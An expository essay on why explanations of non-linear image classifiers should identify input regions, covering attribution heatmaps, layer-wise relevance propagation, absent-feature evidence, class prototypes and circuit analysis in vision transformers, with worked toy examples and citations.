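# Why explanations of non-linear classifiers need to identify the input regions behind a decision

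## Why a non-linear classifier does not explain itself

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "diseased retina". Nearly all accurate classifiers are non-linear, which means, roughly, that the effect of one part of the picture on the result depends on what the other parts contain. They return only the label, without showing which parts of the picture led to it. Since about 2009, machine learning researchers have built methods to identify those parts for individual pictures, but they still disagree about what such an explanation should contain and how much people can conclude from it.

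### From pixels to a score

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each pixel of a grey image has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), as Birchfield explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue, so even a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers.

A classifier is a function, f, that takes this list of numbers and computes a score for each class. When there are several classes, the classifier picks the one with the highest score. When there is only one class to detect, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses the convention that a score above zero means the class is present, a score below zero means it is absent, and zero is the point of greatest uncertainty. Subtracting 0.5 from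 a probability makes it fit this convention. The designers choose the general form of f, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until the scores agree, as far as possible, with the labels people gave to a large set of example images.

### The linear case

In a linear classifier, f computes the score by multiplying each input number by a fixed weight, then adding up the products and a constant called the bias. *Loss Functions*, a lecture at the University of Washington (Krishna, 2025), gives a small example using a grey image of four pixels, with a separate set of weights for each class. Here are the products for two of the classes.

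| Pixel | Value | Weight for "cat" | Share of cat score | Weight for "dog" | Share of dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 56 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 1.5 | 84.0 |
| Top right | 231 | −0.5 | −115.5 | 1.3 | 300.3 |
| Bottom left | 24 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 50.4 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bias | | | 1.1 | | 3.2 |
| Score | | | −96.8 | | 437.9 |

The "dog" score is much higher than the "cat" score, and the table shows why. The bright pixel at the top right lowered the cat score by 115.5 points and raised the dog score by 300.3, far more than any other pixel. Each pixel's contribution to a score is its value times a weight, and these contributions plus the bias add up exactly to the score.

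The bottom right pixel has by far the largest weight for "cat", but it adds only 4 points because it is almost black in this image. A pixel's weight is the number of points each unit of brightness adds, and it stays the same for every image. Its share is the number of points it adds in this particular image. Both come from the same short list of numbers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, are referring to weights when they write that the importance of each feature is the same for every data point in a linear model, but can differ between data points in a non-linear one.

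The shares describe the arithmetic exactly, but nothing beyond it. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) sets a stricter standard, that an explanation should identify what in the input carries information about the class. Three well-known explanation methods for neural networks failed to meet this standard even on linear models.

People accept less transparent classifiers because linear ones miss too much. A linear classifier's weights for one class amount to a single template, which it compares with every image. In a lecture at the University of Michigan, Johnson (2022) showed a learned horse template with two heads, the result of training on images in which some horses face left and others face right. Krishna's lecture gives a more abstract example, in which an input belongs to the class when two features are both positive or both negative.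 A higher value of one feature is then evidence for the class if the other is positive and against it if the other is negative, so no fixed weight can represent its effect. Even so, as Lapuschkin and colleagues note, many scientific fields have stayed with linear models, accepting poorer predictions in return for some insight.

### Two regions and a maximum

A very small non-linear classifier can show what goes wrong. Suppose it detects ships, and earlier steps have reduced the image to two numbers, a for the evidence of a ship in the left half and b for the evidence in the right half. The score is max(a, b) − 0.5, where max(a, b) is the larger of the two numbers. A four-row table shows how the classifier behaves.

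| Evidence (a, b) | Score | Score with left evidence deleted | Score with right evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At (1, 0), where the evidence is in the left half of the image, the classifier reports a ship. Removing that evidence lowers the score below zero, while setting the right half to any value from 0 to 1 leaves the score unchanged, so only the left half matters. At (0, 1), only the right half matters. If ships appear equally often on each side, ranking the two halves over all images correctly gives a tie, but the tie does not show which half mattered in either image.

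A plain sum, a + b − 0.5, would not cause this trouble. Like the maximum, it gives the empty half no share of the score at (1, 0), but under the sum each unit of evidence on the right always adds one unit to the score. Under the maximum, it adds a full unit when the left half is empty and nothing when the left half already holds a ship. The maximum therefore has no fixed list of weights, only weights that depend on the image. Around (1, 0) the classifier behaves like a − 0.5, and around (0, 1) it behaves like b − 0.5. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of the field, introduces non-linear models in the same way, with a curved function of two features that a linear model can approximate near any one point.

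In the row for (1, 1), either half alone is enough for a ship, so deleting one half does not change the label, but deleting both changes it. One could say that both halves drive the prediction or that neither does, and even in this simple example the arithmetic does not settle which.

Many image classifiers take a maximum in a step called max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values and discards the rest. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) shows the same pattern in a classifier trained on points in a plane, where one class fills a triangle. Feature selection, the standard technique for ranking inputs over a whole training set, would correctly rank both coordinates as equally important. But near the hypotenuse and the corners the two coordinates act together, while along each of the other two edges the result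 depends almost entirely on one of them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues examined how their neural network recognised ships in photographs. It responded mainly to the wheelhouse for some ships and to the sails or the bow for others. When importance was averaged over all the ships, it was highest at the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put ships.

Explaining a prediction means showing why the classifier gave this output for this input, while explaining the model means showing what the classifier has learned in general. For a linear classifier, a single list of weights mostly explains both. For the maximum, an importance ranking roughly explains the model but is useless for explaining a prediction. Baehrens and colleagues called the ranking an "ensemble view" and argued that practical data analysis needs an explanation for each individual case.

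General descriptions can be useful even though the ranking fails. The sentence "either half is enough" describes the ship classifier completely, and a reader can work out every row of the table from it. But nobody has such a sentence for a classifier with millions of internal numbers.

### The classifiers that raised the problem

When researchers first took up the question for images, the leading classifiers were bag-of-words models, which have since lost that position. As Bach and colleagues describe it, such a model computes a short numerical description of the local shape, colour or texture in each of many small regions. During training, it groups such descriptions into a vocabulary of typical ones, called "visual words". To summarise an image, it measures how strongly each visual word occurs in it, as one might summarise a document by counting its words and ignoring their order.

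A kernel machine turns this summary into a score. It compares the new image with stored training images using a similarity function, the kernel, and adds up the similarities with learned weights, positive for examples of the class and negative for the others. The score is again a sum, but each term corresponds to a training image rather than to a region of the picture being explained. Tracing the score back to the pixels requires undoing the comparison, the pooling and the assignment to visual words, in that order, and in general none of these steps is linear.

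The Fisher vector classifier records how strongly each local description of the image belongs to each of a set of prototypes, and how far and in which direction it deviates from them. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) studied a version whose last step is an ordinary linear classifier. This linear step does not make the classifier transparent. Its weights would help explain a decision only if a person could find the weighted features in the image, but they apply to entries of the Fisher vector, which depend on the pixels through several non-linear steps.

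Neural networks were by then overtaking both. In a neural network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a non-linear function, and each layer of units feeds its outputs to the next. Without the non-linear function, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum with one weight per pixel, and a table like the one in the four-pixel example would explain it. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026) dates the deep learning revolution from AlexNet, a convolutional network that in 2012 outperformed all earlier methods on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller benchmark with 20 classes, Bach and colleagues measured a mean average precision of 72.12% for a convolutional network and 59.99% for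 Fisher vectors.

### What image classifiers are built on in 2026

Vision transformers have since taken over much of the work once done by convolutional networks. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (2026) explains that a transformer treats an image as a sequence of patches and models the dependencies between them by self-attention. Self-attention extends the problem of the ship classifier, because the network also computes from each image how much one patch counts in the processing of another.

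Few developers now train a classifier from scratch. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) describe the dominant practice as pretraining a large general-purpose vision model and then adapting it to the task at hand. They give CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 as examples and note that such models are moving into clinical decision support and autonomous driving. Meta's DINOv3 learned from images without human labels. Siméoni and colleagues report that it reaches 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet when its 7 billion parameters are frozen and only a linear classifier is trained on top. As with Fisher vectors a decade earlier, the classifier applies a linear last step to features that are highly non-linear in the pixels.

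CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. They can classify a picture by matching it against written descriptions of the classes, so a user may name new classes at the time of use, a shift that Georgia Tech's *CLIP to SigLIP2* lecture sets against the older fixed list of labels. General-purpose language models that accept images will also name what is in a picture. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared the different kinds on 31,250 ImageNet photographs:

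| Classifier | Kind | Accuracy on the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Transformer trained on labelled images | 90.1% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Convolutional network trained on labelled images | 88.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | Image–text model | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model from 2024 | 76.4% |

Label errors caused part of the gap. GPT-4o reached 82.4% after Kisel and colleagues corrected them, and it is now an old model, so the last row is weak evidence of what current language models can do.

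Convolutional networks are also still in use. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) describes them as a strong and widely adopted baseline for finding small defects in manufactured parts, and *From Pixels to Explanations* (2026) uses them alongside transformers to grade diabetic eye disease from retinal images. A hospital or factory may be using either kind. Both kinds are non-linear in the pixels, and neither returns anything like the four-pixel table along with its label.

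### Heatmaps

An attribution method tries to produce such a table anyway. It takes a trained classifier and one image, and gives each pixel or region a relevance score for the prediction. In the convention of Bach and colleagues, a positive score means evidence that the class is present and a negative score means evidence against it. A heatmap shows these scores as colours over the image. For the four-pixel image and the class "cat", it would show one strongly negative square at the top right and three faintly positive ones. For the ship classifier at (1, 0), the left half would be coloured and the right half blank.

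One can check the picture against the formula in those two cases, but not with a real network, where methods that compute relevance differently can produce different heatmaps for the same prediction. A heatmap is also only a partial explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that an ideal explanation would extract the whole causal chain from input to output, but that no such explanation was available and most work used a reduced form, a score for each pixel or feature.

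## The case for explaining each prediction by its image regions

The argument for heatmaps took shape between 2009 and 2019 in a series of papers from Berlin, with Klaus-Robert Müller of the Technical University as their common author. Nobody in the group wrote it out as a list of premises, but it amounts to this:

1. In a non-linear classifier, the features that matter differ from one input to the next.
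2. Someone who must accept or reject a prediction needs the reasons for that prediction. Reasons that hold on average may not apply to it.
3. A bare yes or no does not show where in the image the evidence lies.
4. People can read images, so they can check evidence that someone has marked on one.
5. An explanation of an image classifier's decision should therefore mark the regions of that image that led to it.

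The claims about varying features and about what a decision-maker needs support explaining each prediction separately, whether the input is a photograph or a blood test. Only the claims about images support explaining predictions by region. The evidence for explaining each prediction separately is much stronger than the evidence for using regions.

### Irises and molecules

Baehrens and colleagues defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient ∇p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the positive class for an input x. This explanation vector has one slope for each feature. A positive slope means that raising the feature slightly would raise the probability, and the size of the slope measures by how much.

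In the triangle example, a short step sideways from a point just inside the upright edge leaves the triangle, while a short step up or down does not, so the horizontal slope is large and the vertical slope is close to zero. Just inside the level edge, the reverse is true. Feature selection pools all the points, so it ranks the two coordinates equally and hides this difference.

Pooling can even hide a decisive feature, which is worse than producing a tie. Baehrens and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish versicolor irises from two other species, setosa and virginica. It classed setosa flowers as "not versicolor" because their petals were smaller, and virginica flowers because their petals were larger. When slopes have opposite signs like this, their average over all flowers can be near zero even though the feature decides the label.

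In their main study, Baehrens and colleagues explained predictions of whether a compound is mutagenic, meaning that it can cause mutations in DNA. Drug developers want to weed out such compounds early. The researchers had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds and described each one by 142 numbers, mostly counts of small chemical substructures. They trained a non-linear classifier on 2,000 compounds and computed an explanation vector for each of the other 4,512. Given one mutagenic and one harmless compound, the classifier would rank the mutagenic one higher about 84% of the time.

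Baehrens and colleagues then averaged the slopes over the test compounds and ranked the 142 features. This global ranking, built from individual explanations, agreed with much of what chemists already knew. Nine of the ten substructures known to be toxic came out near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and five substructures known to reduce toxicity came out at the very bottom, with a mean rank of 138.

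Epoxides, small rings of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, were among the toxic substructures. An epoxide pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic" in nearly all the non-steroid compounds that contained one, but in nearly all the steroids with an epoxide the slope was just below zero. Chemists had known since 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect, but the classifier had not been given this information. A chemist who relied on the ranking to judge a steroid would have treated the epoxide as evidence of mutagenicity, although the classifier did not. A second toxic group, the aliphatic nitrosamines, also seemed to matter less in steroids, and Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of that in the pharmaceutical literature.

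This is good evidence that one ranking for all inputs is too coarse, but weaker evidence that only individual explanations will do. "Epoxides do not matter in steroids" is itself a general statement about the classifier, and Baehrens and colleagues found it by comparing the slopes of many steroids with those of many other compounds. Those slopes were individual explanations, but someone still had to think of grouping the steroids separately.

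The demand was not entirely new either. Baehrens and colleagues credit Suermondt, who in 1992 measured how much an expert system's conclusion changed when one piece of evidence was missing, and Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who in 2008 did much the same for individual predictions of trained classifiers.

### The move to pixels

In July 2015 Bach and colleagues extended the demand to images. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the classifier's score back through its steps to give each pixel a share of the score. They attributed the lack of explanation to non-linearity, both in the steps that turn pixels into features and in the final step from features to a score. Without an explanation, they wrote, an expert cannot properly verify the decision. They added that a yes-or-no answer is "sometimes of limited value" when people care more about where something is or how it is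 structured.

Blaming non-linearity for making classifiers hard to interpret is roughly right. But a shallow decision tree is non-linear, and anyone can follow its branches to see why it gave an answer. The Berlin papers make an exception for trees. The image classifiers of 2015 were so hard to interpret because they applied a long chain of non-linear steps to features that have no names.

The complaint that a classifier answers only yes or no combines two wishes. A doctor may want to know where the tumour is, and also which part of the scan led the classifier to report it. Only the second wish supports the argument for heatmaps, because a program that outlines tumours could meet the first without revealing anything about the classifier. Bach and colleagues knew that the two answers could differ. They pointed out that bottles can serve as evidence for a dining table, and sky as evidence for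 an aeroplane standing on the ground. This was one of their reasons for not grading heatmaps by how well they covered the object.

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) said that a classifier should name an image's category and also explain which structures in the image, such as pixels, its decision was based on. They explained each prediction separately because parts of a trained model may be irrelevant to a given image.

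Lapuschkin and colleagues point to medicine, where a professional has to be able to verify a decision because a wrong one can endanger a life. They say explanations let people who know what a decision should rest on check it, and may teach something to people who do not know but trust the classifier. Their example of learning is a classifier that finds splice sites in genes, where explanations picked out the decisive sequence patterns. Someone who neither knows the right reasons nor trusts the classifier can still look for signs of erratic behaviour, but has much less to go on.

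How much classifiers depend on an object's surroundings was then unsettled. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach and colleagues recalled that during the PASCAL VOC contests the amount of context was "a matter of speculation". They expected Fisher vector classifiers to use some, since these process the image as a whole, and called the question "also open" for neural networks. Bach and colleagues posted the first version on 1 December 2015, so the remark describes the field at that date, and the paper itself began to answer it. (Sebastian Bach has since published as Sebastian Lapuschkin, the name on the 2016 conference version.)

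They measured context by dividing the average relevance per pixel outside the hand-drawn box around the object by the average inside it. A high ratio means that the classifier relies heavily on the object's surroundings. The ratio is imprecise because the box can also contain a lot of background, such as the sky around a climbing aeroplane.

On boats, the two classifiers had similar average precision, 77% for the neural network and 71% for the Fisher vectors, but their individual heatmaps differed strikingly. The neural network's relevance lay mostly on the boat, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on the water below it. Bach and colleagues concluded that the Fisher vector classifier would probably do badly on boats out of the water, a weakness its test score did not reveal. On sheep, where the neural network scored much higher, it used the animal's outline. The Fisher vector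 classifier used the texture of the wool, and it treated grass as evidence for a sheep and a human face as evidence against one. Heatmaps suit these cases because wool, grass and water each occupy a region of the image.

In the ship photographs of 2019, the wheelhouse mattered for some ships and the sails or the bow for others, so an average map with a bright centre is useless to someone checking one picture of a sailing ship. An average was informative in 2015, however. Over all the boat photographs in landscape format, it was brightest at the bottom for the Fisher vector classifier, where the water usually is, and in the middle for the neural network. Averaging by position works when the evidence stays in the same part of the frame, as water tends to, and fails when its position varies, as with sails. The ships therefore count against averaging by position, which is a crude summary, but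 not against every summary, since listing the parts that mattered (wheelhouse, sails or bow) is already a better one.

### Evidence without a place

The mutagenicity study is the best evidence for explaining a classifier's decisions one input at a time, but it doesn't support explaining them by image region. Its inputs were mostly counts, which have names but no locations. Extending its result to heatmaps requires assuming that the evidence in a picture is located in particular parts of it.

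Overall brightness does not depend on where the bright pixels are. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "daytime" when its average brightness is above 128, with a score equal to the average minus 128. The four-pixel image used earlier has the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, so its average is 78.25 and its score is −49.75. Each pixel contributes a quarter of its value to the average, which gives 14, 57.75, 6 and 0.5, and a heatmap of these shares has a strong spot at the top right. The shares are correct, but the spot is misleading because swapping that pixel with any other would leave the score unchanged. The same is true for any classifier whose score is a non-linear function of the average.

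Relevance scattered over the whole picture can show that the classifier used the whole picture, but only if the scatter comes from the classifier. Montavon and colleagues set two formal conditions for a heatmap: the relevance scores must add up to the classifier's score, and none may be negative. They pointed out that a heatmap with an equal share for every pixel meets both conditions for every image. So does one that gives the entire score to the first pixel. An even heatmap may therefore reflect evenly spread evidence, or just a method that spreads relevance evenly whatever the evidence.

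Absent features are a harder case, and they came up in the earliest work. When Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten twos from eights, the explanation for one "two" consisted largely of missing strokes that would have made it an eight. Bach and colleagues found the same with neural networks in 2015. The blank space at the top of a 4 was strong evidence for "4", because a line across it would make a 9, and the gaps on the left of a 3 were evidence against "8". When they inverted the most relevant blank pixels, threes turned into eights.

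So a heatmap can mark something missing, at least in digits, because the strokes that are present show where the missing one would go. Bach and colleagues also coded white paper as −1 rather than 0 so that blank pixels could carry evidence. If a blank pixel were coded as 0, its product with any weight would be 0, and their basic rule would give it no relevance.

In the bag-of-words classifiers that Bach and colleagues used, a visual word that is absent from an image can still change the image's similarity to the training examples, and hence the score. An absent word has no location in the image, but its relevance must be included for the total to be right, so they divided it equally among all the local descriptions in the image. If the lack of a "wheel" word raised the score for "boat" by 0.5 in an image with 1,000 local descriptions, each description would receive 0.0005. The total would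 be right, but nobody could tell from the heatmap that the missing "wheel" word had raised the score.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, trained a tiny network to separate images that contain a green pixel from images that do not. Both kinds had between 8 and 12 pixels of other colours, so only the green pixel carried information. For an image without green, Integrated Gradients, a standard attribution method, marked the red and blue pixels. These pixels do raise the network's "no green" score, but they are just as common in images with green. The heatmap does not show the absence of green, which decides the label.

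They then studied networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last feature layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patch was either random or one of those that activated the unit least. The table gives the average activations.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
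| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, the chosen patches removed most of the activation, while random patches had little effect. The difference was smaller in the vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues found some single units that responded to features of one dog breed, such as the Border Collie, and were suppressed by features of a similar one, such as the Leonberger. This makes sense, since telling similar breeds apart partly means ruling out the alternatives. However, the table covers units inside the network and does not show how often a feature's absence changes the final label.

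Hesse and colleagues built a training set of skin lesion images in which every benign image contained a coloured patch and no malignant image did. During training, they penalised the network for placing relevance on the patch when it predicted "benign". This seemed to stop the network from relying on the patch, since it recognised 88% of malignant lesions in images without patches. When they added patches to the malignant images, it recognised only 17%. The network had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. No ordinary heatmap of a malignant lesion could have shown this, because the image contained no patch to mark.

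To find out which absences count towards "malignant", Hesse and colleagues compute the heatmap for "malignant" on benign images, where the patch is present and receives negative relevance. Penalising that relevance too raised the figure from 17% to 43%, but took about twice as much computation. This is a sensible remedy, which they offer as a complement to ordinary heatmaps, but it gives up part of the original claim. The explanation of one prediction now depends on images other than the one being classified, and someone has to choose those images.

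### Relations, and what a region contains

Some evidence lies in how two parts of an image relate. Suppose that a and b again measure what is in the left and right halves, and that a classifier detects matching halves with the score 0.5 − |a − b|. At (1, 1) the score is 0.5, and a method that divides the score among the inputs and treats both halves alike gives each half 0.25. A classifier that adds the two values, with the score a + b − 1.5, also scores 0.5 at (1, 1), so the method produces the same heatmap. But at (0, 0) the matching classifier still scores 0.5, while the adding classifier scores −1.5. The heatmap shows that both halves mattered, but not how the classifier combined them.

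Part of this loss comes from the mathematics. Montavon and colleagues approximate the classifier around a reference image as a sum of terms, then drop those that involve several pixels at once because they are harder to divide among the pixels. For a classifier that depends on how parts fit together, the dropped terms may be the interesting ones. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of methods that look for human concepts inside neural networks, likewise notes that heatmaps do not allow deeper analysis of relations between concepts.

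Even when a heatmap highlights a single region, it can leave unclear which feature of that region mattered. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show three portraits for which a network had predicted three different age groups. All three heatmaps highlight the eyes. Closer analysis showed that the network had detected large irises in the child, more visible white of the eye in the young adult and heavy wrinkles in the oldest person. Another heatmap, for a woodpecker called the northern flicker, marks the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but does not show whether the colour or the shape was decisive, or how the head compares with the feathers. They add that heatmaps for birds almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species.

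The concession is more credible because Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, who developed the original pixel method with Müller, are among the paper's senior authors. They still explain one prediction at a time. Their new method splits the heatmap by the network's internal channels, giving each channel its own heatmap and a figure for its contribution. It also shows other images in which a channel was highly relevant, so that a person can work out what the channel responds to. For the flicker, the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage, and colour was also important.

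This largely answers the objection about colour, texture and shape, and it can show that a feature such as dots runs across the whole body. It also takes more work to interpret. Achtibat and colleagues chose labels such as "red spot" and "black eyes" after looking at the sample images, based on what they call their subjective understanding. Those samples come from other pictures, so a reader who wants to know why the network classified the bird in this photograph as a flicker must first learn what the channel responds to in general.

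## The case for explaining the model instead

Achtibat and colleagues could explain why a network classified one bird as a flicker only after looking at other birds to learn what an internal channel generally responds to. That is already a study of the model, and some researchers think explanation should begin there. Samek and Müller (2019) give a practical reason in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. A patient or doctor wants to understand one diagnosis, but a hospital or regulator may care more about the patterns a system has learned from many patients. A regulator also has to decide on the system before most of the patients it will be used on have been scanned, so it can't inspect heatmaps of their scans.

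Researchers agree less on what a description of the model should contain. It could show what the network has learned about each class, or trace the network's internal computation. A more radical proposal is to build classifiers that people can follow instead of describing opaque ones.

### A picture of what the network has learned

The simplest general description of a model is a short list of the features that matter, which can work very well where features have names. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a score sheet for predicting whether police will arrest a released prisoner again within three years. Four of its five items, such as having two or more prior arrests, add a point, and the fifth, being 40 or older, subtracts one. A learning algorithm chose the items and points, with a penalty for each extra item. The sheet is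 the whole classifier, so it explains both the model and each of its predictions.

Rudin writes that sparsity in pixel space makes no sense. A ship can appear anywhere in the frame, so you can't detect it from a short, fixed list of pixels. Baehrens and colleagues could rank features for mutagenicity only because those features had chemical meanings.

A general description of an image classifier is usually another image. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define interpretation and explanation separately. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that people can make sense of. An explanation is the set of features in that domain that contributed to the decision on a given example. Images and texts are suitable domains because people can look at them or read them, but a network's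 internal word vectors are not. Under these definitions, a picture of a typical boat interprets the class "boat", and a heatmap explains why the network found a boat in a particular photograph.

Activation maximisation is a way to produce the picture. It searches for the input x that solves

maximise log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖²

where p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how much that sum counts. The search repeatedly changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the total. The image it ends with is the prototype.

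This penalty keeps the search from drifting towards extreme inputs by favouring values near zero. As a result, the prototypes are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour. Many look unnatural, even though the network gives them a high probability.

The earlier ship classifier, with the score max(a, b) − 0.5, shows how much the result depends on the penalty. In the table, the score replaces the log probability, and the penalty is half the squared distance from a reference image. The reference is an empty picture, (0, 0), in one column and a picture with a ship in each half, (1, 1), in the other.

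| Evidence (a, b) | Score | Total, reference (0, 0) | Total, reference (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Both columns use the same classifier, but the best input differs. With the empty reference, it has one ship, on either side. With the full reference and inputs limited to values from 0 to 1, it has two ships.

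A more principled choice replaces the penalty with log p(x), where p(x) is a separate model's estimate of how probable the image is among real images. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) times p(x) equals p(x | c) times a constant, so the search is now for the most likely image of the class. This gives more natural prototypes, but Montavon and colleagues warn that if the model of real images overfits its data, it dominates the search, and the prototype looks like a good horse whatever the classifier has learned about horses. For checking a classifier, they therefore advise a weak model, such as one that only favours natural colours. A stronger model suits someone who already trusts the classifier and wants to learn about the concept.

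Another approach searches the outputs of an image generator g, which turns a short code z into an image. The search maximises log p(c | g(z)) − λ‖z‖² over codes instead of pixels. Montavon and colleagues tried all three approaches on a small network for handwritten digits. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only the image model and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits. The network's certainty therefore doesn't show which prototype represents a class better.

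Prototypes can still reveal things that people would not think to check. Samek and Müller mention a network with 1,000 categories that had not learned dumbbells as a separate concept, but associated them with the arm that lifts them. A generated picture of a dumbbell can reveal this because it includes an arm. A heatmap might mark the arm in one photograph, but it would not show whether the network can recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor.

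### From a class to a single input

In the ship table, two prototypes tie for first place with the empty reference, and neither shows that the other side would do as well. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), scores zero and is not clearly a ship. Real classes have the same problem. Montavon and colleagues point out that a class's probability can have several separate peaks, so no single prototype fully represents the class, and they cite work that uses several local prototypes per class.

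A full catalogue is not always necessary. Montavon and colleagues note that biomedical data are often best analysed for one stage of a disease or one patient. One way to make a prototype local is to subtract a further penalty, η‖x − x₀‖², for its distance from a chosen input x₀. In the ship classifier, with x₀ = (0, 0.6) and no other penalty, the prototype is (0, 0.7) when η = 5 and (0, 0.61) when η = 50. As η grows, the prototype approaches x₀ and becomes uninformative. Montavon and colleagues conclude that the question must then change from what a good example of the class looks like to which features of this input make it representative of the class.

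The example supports this argument. The tiny difference between the prototype and the input lies entirely in the right half, and it points in the same direction as the slopes that Baehrens and colleagues proposed as an explanation. But the argument shows only that prototypes are the wrong tool for explaining the decision on a single input, as when a doctor asks why a network reported a tumour in a particular scan. It does not show that explanations of single inputs can replace prototypes, which are still useful to a regulator who wants to know what a typical tumour looks like according to the network.

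Several local prototypes are one compromise, and grouping many heatmaps into recurring strategies is another, which Lapuschkin and colleagues adopted in 2019.

### The mechanism inside the network

Montavon and colleagues aim for what they call a functional understanding, a description of how a network's output depends on its input that leaves aside its inner workings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those inner workings by finding features, the patterns a network represents internally, and the circuits that compute with them.

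A description of a classifier's inputs and outputs may be entirely correct and still not be enough to repair it. The sentence "either half is enough" predicts every output of the ship classifier, but someone who wanted the classifier to stop responding to the left half would have to study the mechanism to learn which internal number to change.

Neural networks are hard to explain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has units by letting them overlap.

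Sparse autoencoders are a common remedy. They express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a much larger learned set, and people often find these features easier to interpret than single units. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier vision research that calls for interpreting a feature through controlled interventions on it, as well as through the images that activate it most.

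Most of these tools come from research on language models and have only recently been applied to images. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) both adapt transcoders. A transcoder replaces part of a network's computation with a sparser substitute so that researchers can trace how early features influence later ones.

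*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete results on image classification. In a vision transformer, each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. Żukowska and colleagues treat each contribution from one component to a later one as a connection, and look for the smallest set of connections enough to recognise a class.

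For a class such as "zebra", they take 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly. Software makes a second version of each by cutting out the animal and filling the hole with plausible background. They run the network on both versions, then go through the connections one at a time, replacing the signal from the original photograph with the signal from the edited one. If the score for "zebra" hardly changes, they drop the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit, which is faithful if the network keeps nearly all its accuracy when only those connections carry the original signal.

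On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, the circuits kept near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. The best competing method needed about ten times as many. Related classes had similar circuits. For example, the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many connections, and the circuit for "revolver" most resembled those for rifles. The accuracy figure covers only photographs of each circuit's own class, so a circuit that predicted "zebra" too often could also score well. Combined circuits for different classes could tell those classes apart without further training, which is reassuring.

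Stronger evidence comes from using circuits to change what a network does. Writing a word on a picture can mislead OpenCLIP, an image–text model. Żukowska and colleagues found the circuits that respond to such writing and weakened the signal in them. With large text, the attacks' success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. With text in a frame around the picture, the success rate fell from 39.5% to 3.1%, but accuracy dropped more, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Weakening random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. A heatmap could have shown that the network was responding to the writing, but not how to stop it.

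The circuits are less helpful to someone who wants to know which parts of an image the network used. ViT-B has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which makes about 2,000 connections in this scheme, so a circuit with a tenth of them still has about 200 unlabelled connections. There is also no single circuit for each class, as circuits found from different samples of the same class shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, with several overlapping circuits each sufficient for the classification, much as either half of the picture is enough for the ship classifier at (1, 1).

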